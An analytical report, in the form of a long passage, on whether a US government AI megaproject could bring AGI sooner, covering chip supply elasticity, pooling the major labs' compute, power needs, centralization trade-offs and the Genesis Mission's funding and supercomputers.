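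A government megaproject could easily afford to hire AI researchers. Paying 500 people $10 million each, enough for the core team that Aschenbrenner predicts, would cost $5 billion a year, about 2 percent of an Apollo-sized budget. But companies can afford such salaries too. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to make his rival look desperate, but competition for a small group of people was clearly intense. Raising pay can move researchers between employers long before it increases the number of researchers.

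Immigration law gives the state an advantage in hiring foreign specialists. Most American companies that want to hire them on H-1B visas compete for 85,000 places a year, a limit that only Congress can raise. The law exempts universities and government research organizations from this limit. Leading researchers can often qualify for other visas, so the exemption would matter more for the engineers who work with them. A secret project would lose much of this advantage, because access to classified information generally requires American citizenship.

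### What extra spending does to prices

Economists measure how readily producers respond to higher prices by the elasticity of supply, e. If prices rise by 1 percent, output rises by about e percent. Spending is price times quantity. When total spending is multiplied by s, and companies keep their own budgets fixed in dollars, price and quantity change as follows:

price multiplier = s^(1/(1+e))

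quantity multiplier = s^(e/(1+e))

If the supply elasticity e is 0.5, doubling total spending raises the price of a chip by 59 percent and the number of chips by 26 percent. At fivefold annual growth in compute, the extra chips equal ln 1.26 / ln 5 = 0.14 years of growth, or about seven weeks. If e is 2, the same money buys 59 percent more chips, equal to 0.29 years of growth. The elasticities in the table are illustrative. The last column uses the one-third increase in spending that an Apollo-sized budget would add.

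| Elasticity of supply | Price after spending doubles | Chips after spending doubles | Time gained from doubling | Time gained from an Apollo-sized budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed output) | ×2.00 | ×1.00 | None | None |
| 0.1 | ×1.88 | ×1.07 | 2 weeks | 6 days |
| 0.5 | ×1.59 | ×1.26 | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2 | ×1.26 | ×1.59 | 15 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Unlimited | ×1.00 | ×2.00 | 22 weeks | 9 weeks |

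With e at 0.5 and spending doubled, the state would still get chips amounting to as many as 63 percent of the industry's original output. Of that, 26 points would be extra chips that suppliers made in response to higher prices, and 37 points would be chips that would otherwise have gone to companies. A government that wanted one very large cluster might accept this, even though the industry as a whole would gain only seven weeks.

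Published discussion of supply elasticity is mostly qualitative. In a conference abstract for the trade association SEMI, the memory-chip analyst Mike Howard says that slow tool deliveries, line conversions and fab construction hold back supply over several years, but he gives no number.

Micron's results allow a rough estimate of supply elasticity. Its quarterly revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year, to $54.2 billion, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. If its output grew by half, its prices rose 3.2-fold, which gives an elasticity of ln 1.5 / ln 3.2, or 0.35. That growth assumption is generous, because Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity across the industry to grow that much only over 2026–28. Micron would have expanded somewhat without the price rise, and it may have sold a more expensive mix of products, so the estimate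 only suggests that the true short-run figure is below 0.5. Over five years it should be higher, because new plants have time to open.

The formula fits TSMC badly, because the company does not raise prices enough to bring demand down to supply. Wei told analysts that customers could not survive sudden four- or fivefold price increases. TSMC instead divides its limited output among them and says it does not favor any of them. A new government buyer with unlimited funds would have to persuade TSMC to give it a place in the queue, or use legal powers to take one.

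### Would guaranteed demand increase supply?

Suppliers do not appear to need more capital. TSMC held about $110 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. Samsung's chip division earned an operating profit of $79.7 billion in the third quarter, 15 times as much as a year earlier, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*. Customers are trying to buy more chips than these companies can make. If $730 billion of private spending cannot make fabs open sooner, there is little reason to expect another $244 billion to do so. On this view, state spending would mostly raise prices, and much of the money would go to the suppliers' shareholders.

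On the opposing view, supply is fixed today because of decisions the suppliers made earlier. The AI boom began in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, SemiAnalysis notes. A chipmaker that builds too little loses some sales, but building too much may leave it with idle factories for years. When an analyst asked Wei in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous" about it himself, according to Tom's Hardware. He also discounts what customers tell him. He said in July that "all the truth together is not a truth," because each customer reports its own needs honestly but they are all aggressive.

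Memory makers also remain wary of overinvestment that could end in another collapse, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI. By July investors were already worrying about oversupply, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

A government could take on some of that risk. Suppose a memory plant would cost $20 billion and earn $30 billion over its life if AI demand holds up, but only $5 billion if it collapses. With even odds, the expected return is $17.5 billion, so the company does not build. If the state promises to buy enough of the output in a slump to raise the lower figure to $12 billion, the expected return becomes $21 billion and the plant goes ahead. The state pays $7 billion if the slump comes and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of $3.5 billion. Because the state buys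 only in a slump, it does not compete with companies for chips during the shortage.

If fear of a slump were still the main obstacle, suppliers would be expanding cautiously. Their plans in 2026 do not look cautious.

TSMC spent $101 billion on capital projects over the past three years. It first budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, then raised this to $60–64 billion in July. In October it raised its sales growth forecast to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts expect it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027. Samsung is raising its capital spending by 62 percent in 2026, to $63 billion, and expects record spending in 2027.

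SK Hynix has brought forward the timeline for its cluster of fabs at Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years but still says that supply will fall short of AI demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). The memory makers now blame much of the delay on increasingly complex manufacturing (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*), which a purchase guarantee cannot simplify.

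Private customers have also begun to offer the guarantees themselves. Micron has 26 long-term agreements, some running to 2031, and SK Hynix has five-year deals with about ten major clients. Samsung wants to place 60 to 70 percent of its future capacity under contract. But Micron's customers have backed their agreements with $32 billion in financial pledges, less than the company's revenue in a single quarter, and a struggling AI company might fail to honor its contract during the slump its supplier fears. A government is more likely to pay, and could commit for ten or fifteen years.

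Suppliers' fear of overbuilding therefore explains the 2026 shortage better than it explains how much they are building now. A state guarantee would have helped most in 2023. A guarantee now could still add capacity for the 2030s beyond what private contracts cover, or pay for fabs to keep some capacity idle as a reserve.

The terms of state funding would matter, because companies can hold back output to protect profits as well as out of caution. The market research firm IDC (2026) described "deliberate supply discipline" in June among memory makers, who were putting profit ahead of volume. A company that profits from scarcity has no reason to respond to a vague promise of future purchases. The state would have to tie its money to extra output by a fixed date, and check that the company had not already planned that output.

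### The first two years

A government that made its decisions in January 2027 would see results on roughly this schedule, if suppliers kept to their usual times.

| Response | Usual time | Earliest results |
|---|---|---|
| Switch wafers or production lines to AI chips | Months | 2027 |
| Build a large data center with power available | 4 to 16 months | May 2027 to May 2028 |
| Build a new fab | 2 to 3 years | 2029 to 2030 |
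| Bring that fab to full output | 1 to 2 more years | 2030 to 2032 |
| Build a power plant larger than 3 GW | About 5 years | 2032 |
| Develop a new chip process and bring it to high volume | 5 to 7 years | 2032 to 2034 |

Almost every AI chip available in 2027 and 2028 will come from a fab that already exists or is under construction. In those years a state project could take chips from other buyers, move some capacity from phones to AI, and help unfinished plants open sooner, though only slightly. TSMC had planned to open its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027, and by October had narrowed that to the third quarter. If the state raised AI chip output by 10 percent, it would gain about three weeks at a growth rate of fivefold a year.

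The gains from new fabs come later and could be larger. If purchase commitments signed in 2027 raised the output of AI chips in 2031 by 30 percent, compute would reach a given level about two months sooner if it were growing fivefold a year, or four and a half months sooner if shortages had slowed growth to a doubling each year. The new fabs will not affect the date of AGI if it arrives before they reach full production.

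## Would pooling the labs' chips allow a larger training run sooner?

A government that cannot get many more chips before 2029 can still pool the ones developers already have. This would probably let a single project reach a given size of training run nine to thirteen months sooner. It would bring AGI forward by less, perhaps four to six months, and delays from the merger could cancel much of that gain.

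### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho worked out in two ways how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027. The first starts from money. They assume $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in the first year, and 30 percent more in each later year. The project then has

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.7 × 10²² operations a second

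or about 17 million H100-equivalents. If the chips work at 40 percent of their rated speed, and 8-bit numbers double that speed, a 100-day run comes to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The second calculation starts from chips. American owners held AI hardware worth about $99 billion, and Berg and Ho projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together these would amount to some 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That estimate is too high under the assumptions of their first calculation, which give 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the same chips. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require the chips to run at about 64 percent of their rated speed. The corrected figure still supports their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is nearly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run they knew of.

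One estimate puts a pooled run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in December 2027 about two years ahead of schedule, but the lead depends on how fast private runs grow. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest private run grows fourfold a year from there, it reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around August 2029, which gives the pooled project a lead of 20 months. At fivefold growth, the lead is only a year. Both rates fit the record since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

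The schedule is also tight. Chips bought in the third year supply 42 percent of the compute in the first calculation, and they would have to be running by September for a 100-day run to end in December.

Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that pooling the labs' chips would multiply the largest project's compute four- or fivefold, even without faster growth in energy supply. They count this as about a year gained.

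### How much power the chips would draw

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW. They start from an eight-chip H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts, add 10 percent for cooling and other overhead, and allow for newer chips that use less energy. They also reduce the figure to account for 40 percent utilization. Without that reduction, it would be 18.5 GW.

A chip's power use does not fall in proportion to the arithmetic it does. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, recorded almost 3,000 training runs on single chips. An Nvidia A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4 percent of its peak arithmetic rate and 307 watts at 28 percent, so 70 times the arithmetic took only 1.6 times the power. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and they use a good deal of electricity while waiting.

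But assuming full power overstates the demand. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, analyzed 64 H100 servers training a model the size of GPT-3. The servers averaged 75 percent of their rated power and peaked at 83 percent. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), a single server training a Llama model drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts with its chips busy 93 percent of the time. At those percentages of rated power, the project would need about 14 GW on average and above 15 GW at peak.

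Estimates for whole fleets are also well above 7.4 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that a 2030 machine equal to about 20 million H100s would need 9 GW. At that ratio, the project's 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 12 GW. The world's first 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and at that ratio the project would need at least 18 GW.

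The 8.8 GW of new gas plant that Berg and Ho relied on would therefore run about 17 million H100-equivalents instead of 27 million. Although the error is large in gigawatts, it would set the training run back by only about four months at fourfold annual growth. It also matters only if the government wants all the chips at one site, because chips that stay where they are already have electricity. By July 2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

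### The estimate in late 2026

The chips have arrived sooner than Berg and Ho expected, but the national project has not started. *Largest AI Data Center* counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States has three-quarters of the computing power. If it also has three-quarters of the chips sold, and the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, American data centers passed 27 million H100-equivalents around the middle of 2026, about eighteen months early.

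This changes what state money could add. A project that started in January 2027 with $244 billion a year could afford a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, if hardware kept improving by 30 percent a year for each dollar. The memory shortage makes that doubtful. On the fourfold trend, private developers would already have reached that size in August 2029, so the purchases alone would gain nothing. (Nobody outside the companies knows whether they are still on that trend, because they have published little about training compute since 2024.)

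Pooling would still help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1.00 million at Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million at SpaceXAI. The total, 6.1 million, is 3.5 times what OpenAI was using. These estimates have wide ranges. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, the top of its range, it would have the most compute of the five, and pooling would multiply that by only 2.8.

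If all five grow 3.3-fold a year, together they will hold 27 million H100-equivalents by about March 2027. OpenAI alone would reach that total in about April 2028. These newer data support Berg and Ho's claim that pooling saves about a year, at least when measured by fleet size.

A government could also take chips from outside the labs, which use less than a third of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, almost nine times OpenAI's fleet. That difference equals 16 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. But the government would be taking chips from cloud customers and from the systems that choose advertisements and videos, and most of those chips were never available for training frontier models.

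### What a merger would have to overcome

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so they could not hand them over on their own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even with the legal power to pool chips, the government would have to deal with the companies that own them as well as the labs that rent them.

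The labs also use different kinds of chips. Google and Amazon design their own, and Google's made up around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Engineers tune a training program closely to one family of chips and the network that connects them. Moving it to another family means rewriting the low-level code and checking that small differences in rounding do not spoil a long run. A project manager might therefore train on one family and use the others for research. If that kept a third of the pool out of the main run, the multiple would fall from 3.5 to 2.3, and the time gained, at fivefold annual growth, would fall from nine months to six.

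A harder problem is that the chips are far apart. Thirteen large American sites held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the largest single site held 80,000 in August 2024, and that record has doubled every seven months since. If the trend continues, the largest site will hold about 4 million at the end of 2027 and won't reach 27 million until mid-2029. A run on 27 million chips in 2027 would therefore have to span many sites.

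Some ways of dividing a training run work much better over long distances than others. Tensor parallelism splits single calculations across chips, which must sit close together because they exchange results constantly. Distant sites can more easily each train a full copy of the model on their own share of the data, then average their changes to the model's parameters after each step. For a model with 2 trillion parameters at two bytes each, sending one set of changes over a 10-terabit-a-second link takes about three seconds. If a step takes 20 seconds and computation stops during the exchange, the sites lose about 14 percent of their time. Averaging only every tenth step cuts the loss to under 2 percent, but the copies diverge between exchanges and the model may learn less from each step.

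More sites also mean more data in each training step, and past a certain amount, extra data adds little. A fault at one site can hold up all the others. Work that Enskat and Wiesner cite found that each chip does less useful arithmetic as training spreads over more chips, because it spends more time communicating. Multi-site training is still possible, and Epoch AI lists it among the ways developers could keep enlarging their runs, but these problems make 40 percent utilization optimistic for 27 million chips.

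About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, which means running finished models for users. If the other labs divide their chips similarly, pooling only the research chips would give 3.5 times OpenAI's research fleet, and adding the inference chips would raise that to 7 times. At fivefold annual growth, adding the inference chips would gain another five months, but it would also cut off around a billion users and much of the revenue that pays for next year's chips. At the rent Google pays SpaceX for chips, compensation for a million of them would be roughly $27 billion for 100 days.

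The sequence of trial runs also takes time. A 500-fold jump from Grok 3 takes three steps if each run is eight times the size of the last. A large pool can finish the smaller runs quickly, since a run one-eighth the size of a 100-day run takes under two weeks on the same chips. But engineers still have to find out what went wrong in each run before they commit to the next size. If that takes two months after each of the first two runs, it would reduce a gain of about a year by four months.

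### What a year of compute is worth

The estimate that pooling saves a year assumes that a lab working alone would wait until its fleet was large enough to finish the run in 100 days. The lab could instead start on the same day as the pool and take longer. A run that takes the pool 100 days would take OpenAI about 350 days with a fixed fleet. If OpenAI added chips during the run, fast enough to grow its fleet 3.3-fold a year, it would finish in about 234 days, and pooling would deliver the model only four to five months sooner. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips this way with some engineering effort, and that runs remain worthwhile up to about nine months.

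Better algorithms also reduce the number of years gained by pooling. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from threefold, for the first and longest stage of training, to tenfold, for the whole process. The table applies the years-gained formula to a pool 3.5 times the size of OpenAI's fleet and ignores any delays from the merger.

| What arrives sooner | Assumed yearly growth | Time gained |
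|---|---|---|
| A fleet of a given size | Chips 3.3× | 13 months |
| A 100-day run of a given size | Compute 4× to 5× | 9 to 11 months |
| A given capability | Compute 4×, algorithms 3× | 6 months |
| A given capability | Compute 4×, algorithms 10× | 4 months |

At the slope Cunningham and colleagues use, 3.5 times the training compute would raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 8 points. That is half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. A pooled run would therefore improve one model substantially, but the improvement would be well short of a change in kind.

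A lack of data may limit a very large run. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, a run with 500 times the compute needs about 22 times the data. Some researchers expect a shortage of good data, while others think better algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the data they already have.

The giant run may be more valuable than the table suggests, because algorithmic progress has so far improved capability mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this argument, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling compute then quadruples capability if algorithms are already good enough for much larger runs, but only doubles it if they are not. Researchers don't yet know which case applies at 10²⁹ FLOP, and a pooled run would be one way to find out.

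### One giant run, or more research?

In 2024 OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its research and development compute on final training runs. The rest went largely to experiments, and Chinese companies divide their compute similarly. If half of a lab's chips serve customers and a tenth of the remainder goes to final runs, those runs use 5 percent of the fleet's yearly output. The whole fleet working for 100 days would provide 27 percent of that output. OpenAI could therefore do a single run more than five times as large as all its final runs in a year combined, which is a bigger increase than it would get from merging with its four rivals. It has chosen not to, which suggests that it values experiments more than sheer size. Commercial pressure explains some of that choice, since a lab that stopped serving customers for 100 days would lose them, but it does not explain why so little of the research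 compute goes to final runs.

AI research has also begun to use compute to run agents that write software. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for these coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on them rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

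If AI research can now turn chips into better algorithms, pooling chips might start a loop in which better algorithms improve models and better models speed up research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. They put the first at about 1 and the third at 6.5, so each additional point on the capabilities index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

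They get the recent figure of about 9 percent by spreading Anthropic's fourfold gain, which they think is very likely an overestimate, over the 16 points between the two Claude models. At 9 percent the product is about 0.6, so the loop amplifies progress but does not sustain an acceleration by itself. They believe the figure is rising. In a note for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, two of them wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

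Under the same calibration, the return to research is about 1, so 3.5 times the research effort would eventually make algorithms roughly 3.5 times as efficient. That has the same effect as 3.5 times the training compute, and it carries over to every later model. But the gain takes time to arrive, and it requires 3.5 times the researchers or AI agents as well as the chips.

Pooling also doesn't increase the total number of experiments. Five labs that can each run 100 experiments can still run only 500 after they merge. The gain comes from sharing results and avoiding duplicate work. If each lab now spends 60 of its 100 experiments on the same questions as the other four, the five labs together run 260 distinct experiments, while a merged project could run 500. It is unknown how much work the labs duplicate, and they could share some results without merging.

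A giant run could be worthwhile even if the goal is research, because a smarter model makes every research agent better. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 that imply a gain of one index point is worth as much as running agents on 16 to 35 percent more chips. The 8 points from a pooled run would then be worth between 3 and 12 times as many chips, and the pool would be free for other work after 100 days. They warn that these estimates are out of date and combine two separate studies. If the estimates are right, they favor occasional large runs with research in between, which is roughly what the labs already do separately. Using the pool mostly for one enormous run would probably be a mistake.

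### One project or several rivals?

Pooling chips for more than a single run means merging much of the labs' work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says that the combined compute would speed up American development, but that more bureaucracy, less innovation and a possible Chinese response, such as a blockade of Taiwan, could slow it down. It finds no obvious answer on whether development would be faster overall.

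Critics of a merger argue that it would give a country only one chance at a well-run project instead of several. Suppose one lab in six is at least twice as productive as the typical lab with the same chips. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of five labs will on average be about 2.2 times as productive as the typical one. A merged project of typical quality would then keep a factor of only about 1.6 from its 3.5-fold advantage in chips, equivalent to three and a half months of growth at fivefold a year. It would keep the full advantage if the best lab's managers ran the whole pool as well as they ran their own company.

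Forethought argues that a larger American lead over China could reduce racing, because the United States could slow down when AI became dangerous and still stay ahead. But a merger would bring that benefit only if China did not speed up in response and the leaders who merged the labs to win were then willing to pause, and Forethought doubts both. A merger would also end the race among American labs, but it would remove rivals who examine each other's models and have an incentive to expose misconduct.

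Supporters of a single project reply that fewer organizations mean fewer systems to defend and fewer people who can leak. Forethought agrees that a single project's model would probably be harder to steal, but expects attempts to steal it to be more determined and to start earlier. It also sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several labs.

Forethought judges centralization "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the whole question very unclear. A single project would have no Western competitor, would work closely with the government and would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. That makes a coup easier and could leave a small group in permanent control. Forethought puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and says that many others put it higher. A reader who also puts it higher, and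 who thinks competition is the main reason labs neglect safety, could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about centralization.

One of the designs Forethought mentions would avoid a full merger. A central body would handle only the first stage of training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt the resulting models and compete to sell them. OpenAI spent a tenth of its research compute on final runs in 2024. If all five labs contributed that share of theirs, the joint run would be 3.5 times the size of OpenAI's own, and the labs would keep the other nine-tenths. However, they would have to agree on a single recipe for the model, which is much of what they compete on.

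## Does the Genesis Mission speed up frontier AI?

The Genesis Mission, the US government's program to apply AI to science, has so far done very little to bring AGI closer. It pools public computers and data, not the AI labs' chips, and its one new supercomputer is tiny compared with private ones. Most of its projects only began in the second half of 2026. It could still speed up AGI later if it produces useful data, better chips or faster ways to connect power plants to the grid.

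### What the order created

President Trump launched the mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to build an American Science and Security Platform, which would combine the computers, datasets and instruments of the department's 17 national laboratories with models and computing from private companies.

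Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, described to Congress how this can work. A scientist asks a question. Software then books time on a supercomputer, waits for the results, analyzes them, starts an experiment and uses the outcome to choose the next step. According to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*, Gil said in December 2025 that the laboratories already had workflows like this.

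The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges. It gave the department 270 days, or until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on one of them. The order provided no money, because only Congress can do that, and it makes the demonstration "subject to available appropriations".

The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. The goal appears in a Department of Energy release (2025) from the same day as the order, but not in the order itself. Gil applies it to the roughly $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). He and the laboratory directors have declined to tie success to any single breakthrough.

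The section of the order that establishes the Genesis Mission defines it as applying AI to scientific discovery, so it isn't a project to build AGI. The models the order calls for specialize in particular sciences, and none of its deadlines concerns a general-purpose system. However, the order's opening includes a promise of a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and the platform has to support the training of large models.

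### The first year's money

The Department of Energy began with $320 million in December 2025 for a shared science cloud and groups of laboratories that build scientific models. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for teams to work on its challenges, and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It selected 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to apply AI to nuclear energy.

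In October the Department of Energy added $159 million for twelve second-phase projects, which continue work that teams had started, and selected six more first-phase projects. That brought the portfolio to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The twelve awards average about $13 million. A team that spent 80 percent of the average award on hardware could buy fewer than 100 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at the price SpaceX expects to pay.

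In July the administration announced over $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission from more than 15 agencies. The agencies will contribute research awards, calls for proposals, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The $5 billion is therefore not a single fund, and some of it may be money the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway.

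Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that eleven of them account for $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. A pledge in credits may cost a company less than its stated value, especially if the company values the credits at list price.

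Even the $5 billion is only about 4 percent of a Manhattan-sized annual budget. If agencies spent all of it on AI chips and data centers in one year, it would add 0.7 percent to the four largest companies' capital spending. That would gain about a day and a half by the formula used earlier, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

The administration asked Congress for more money in its 2027 budget, including $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to set up several AI supercomputers. In April, the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said "We need a lot more," but that it had been hard to define exactly how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

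Both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November proposed capping spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. At the end of November, the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

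Representative Chuck Fleischmann had said in October that he expected the full-year bill to pass by then, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. But the White House had sent Congress a list of items it wanted in another stopgap bill, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Stopgap laws generally hold programs at the previous year's funding level and keep agencies from starting new ones, so another one would probably delay any new supercomputers that depend on 2027 money.

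### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Critics suspect that the mission is growing at the expense of other science. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. The administration's budget request helps explain the suspicion, because it combined the $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing with a 13 percent cut to the department's Office of Science, to $7.1 billion. The request is evidence of the administration's priorities, but it does not show that Gil's office moved money Congress had approved for something else.

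Research funding can shift toward AI without any formal transfer. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who was trying to renew a federal grant when he learned in January that the program behind it was ending. He then won Genesis money for a proposal to use AI to design genomes. His laboratory was already developing algorithms for this. A biologist who did not use AI would have had a harder time replacing the grant.

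A shift like this can bring AGI closer only if it increases total AI research, which it may do if the money is taken from biology or physics.

### The machines

The mission's first dedicated supercomputer, Lux, opened to scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. It has a little over 4,000 AMD chips and a peak speed of 20 exaflops (2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second) at 8-bit precision, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at that precision, so Lux equals roughly 10,000 H100s. Running full time, it could train GPT-4 in about two months and Grok 3 in more than three years.

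AMD paid part of the cost of Lux and gets half of its computing time, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The half left for Genesis is equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025.

In October 2025, Nvidia and Oracle announced two more supercomputers for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Equinox was due in the first half of 2026 and Solstice had no date, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* (2025). Equinox appears to be late, since in November 2026 the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) still described the mission as having deployed its first AI supercomputer, meaning Lux.

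Berkeley Lab planned to install Doudna, a general scientific supercomputer built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, in late 2026. It received a pilot system with 144 Blackwell chips in January. Oak Ridge expects to receive Discovery, which uses AMD's MI430X chips, in 2028, according to 北村's *AMD、次世代スーパーコンピューターでGenesis Missionを推進* (2026). Lux and Discovery are part of one $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

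The H100-equivalents and power in the table are estimates based on 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell and two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the ratio for the world's AI chips in late 2025. The last row extrapolates from Epoch AI's finding that the largest site doubles every seven months.

| Machine | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | About 4,030 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | 7 MW | Opened November 2026 |
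| Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,000 | 17 MW | Due by mid-2026, apparently late |
| Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250,000 | 170 MW | No date |
| Doudna | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unknown | Unknown | Planned for late 2026 |
| Discovery | AMD MI430X | Unknown | Unknown | Delivery in 2028 |
| Largest private site | Various | 1.2 million | 800 MW | November 2026, on trend |

Nvidia claims 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Argonne's Solstice and Equinox together. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* says this almost certainly refers to arithmetic at very low precision. Dividing the figure by an H100's usual 10¹⁵ operations a second would therefore give 2.2 million H100-equivalents, eight times too many. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, by contrast, understates Lux's AI capacity because it uses 64-bit arithmetic. Lux is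 only fourteenth on it, but would place higher on a list of public machines ranked by AI arithmetic.

Epoch AI's trend puts the largest private site above 250,000 H100-equivalents by August 2025, two months before Nvidia announced Solstice. HotHardware still expected Solstice to remain among the world's most powerful AI systems for years.

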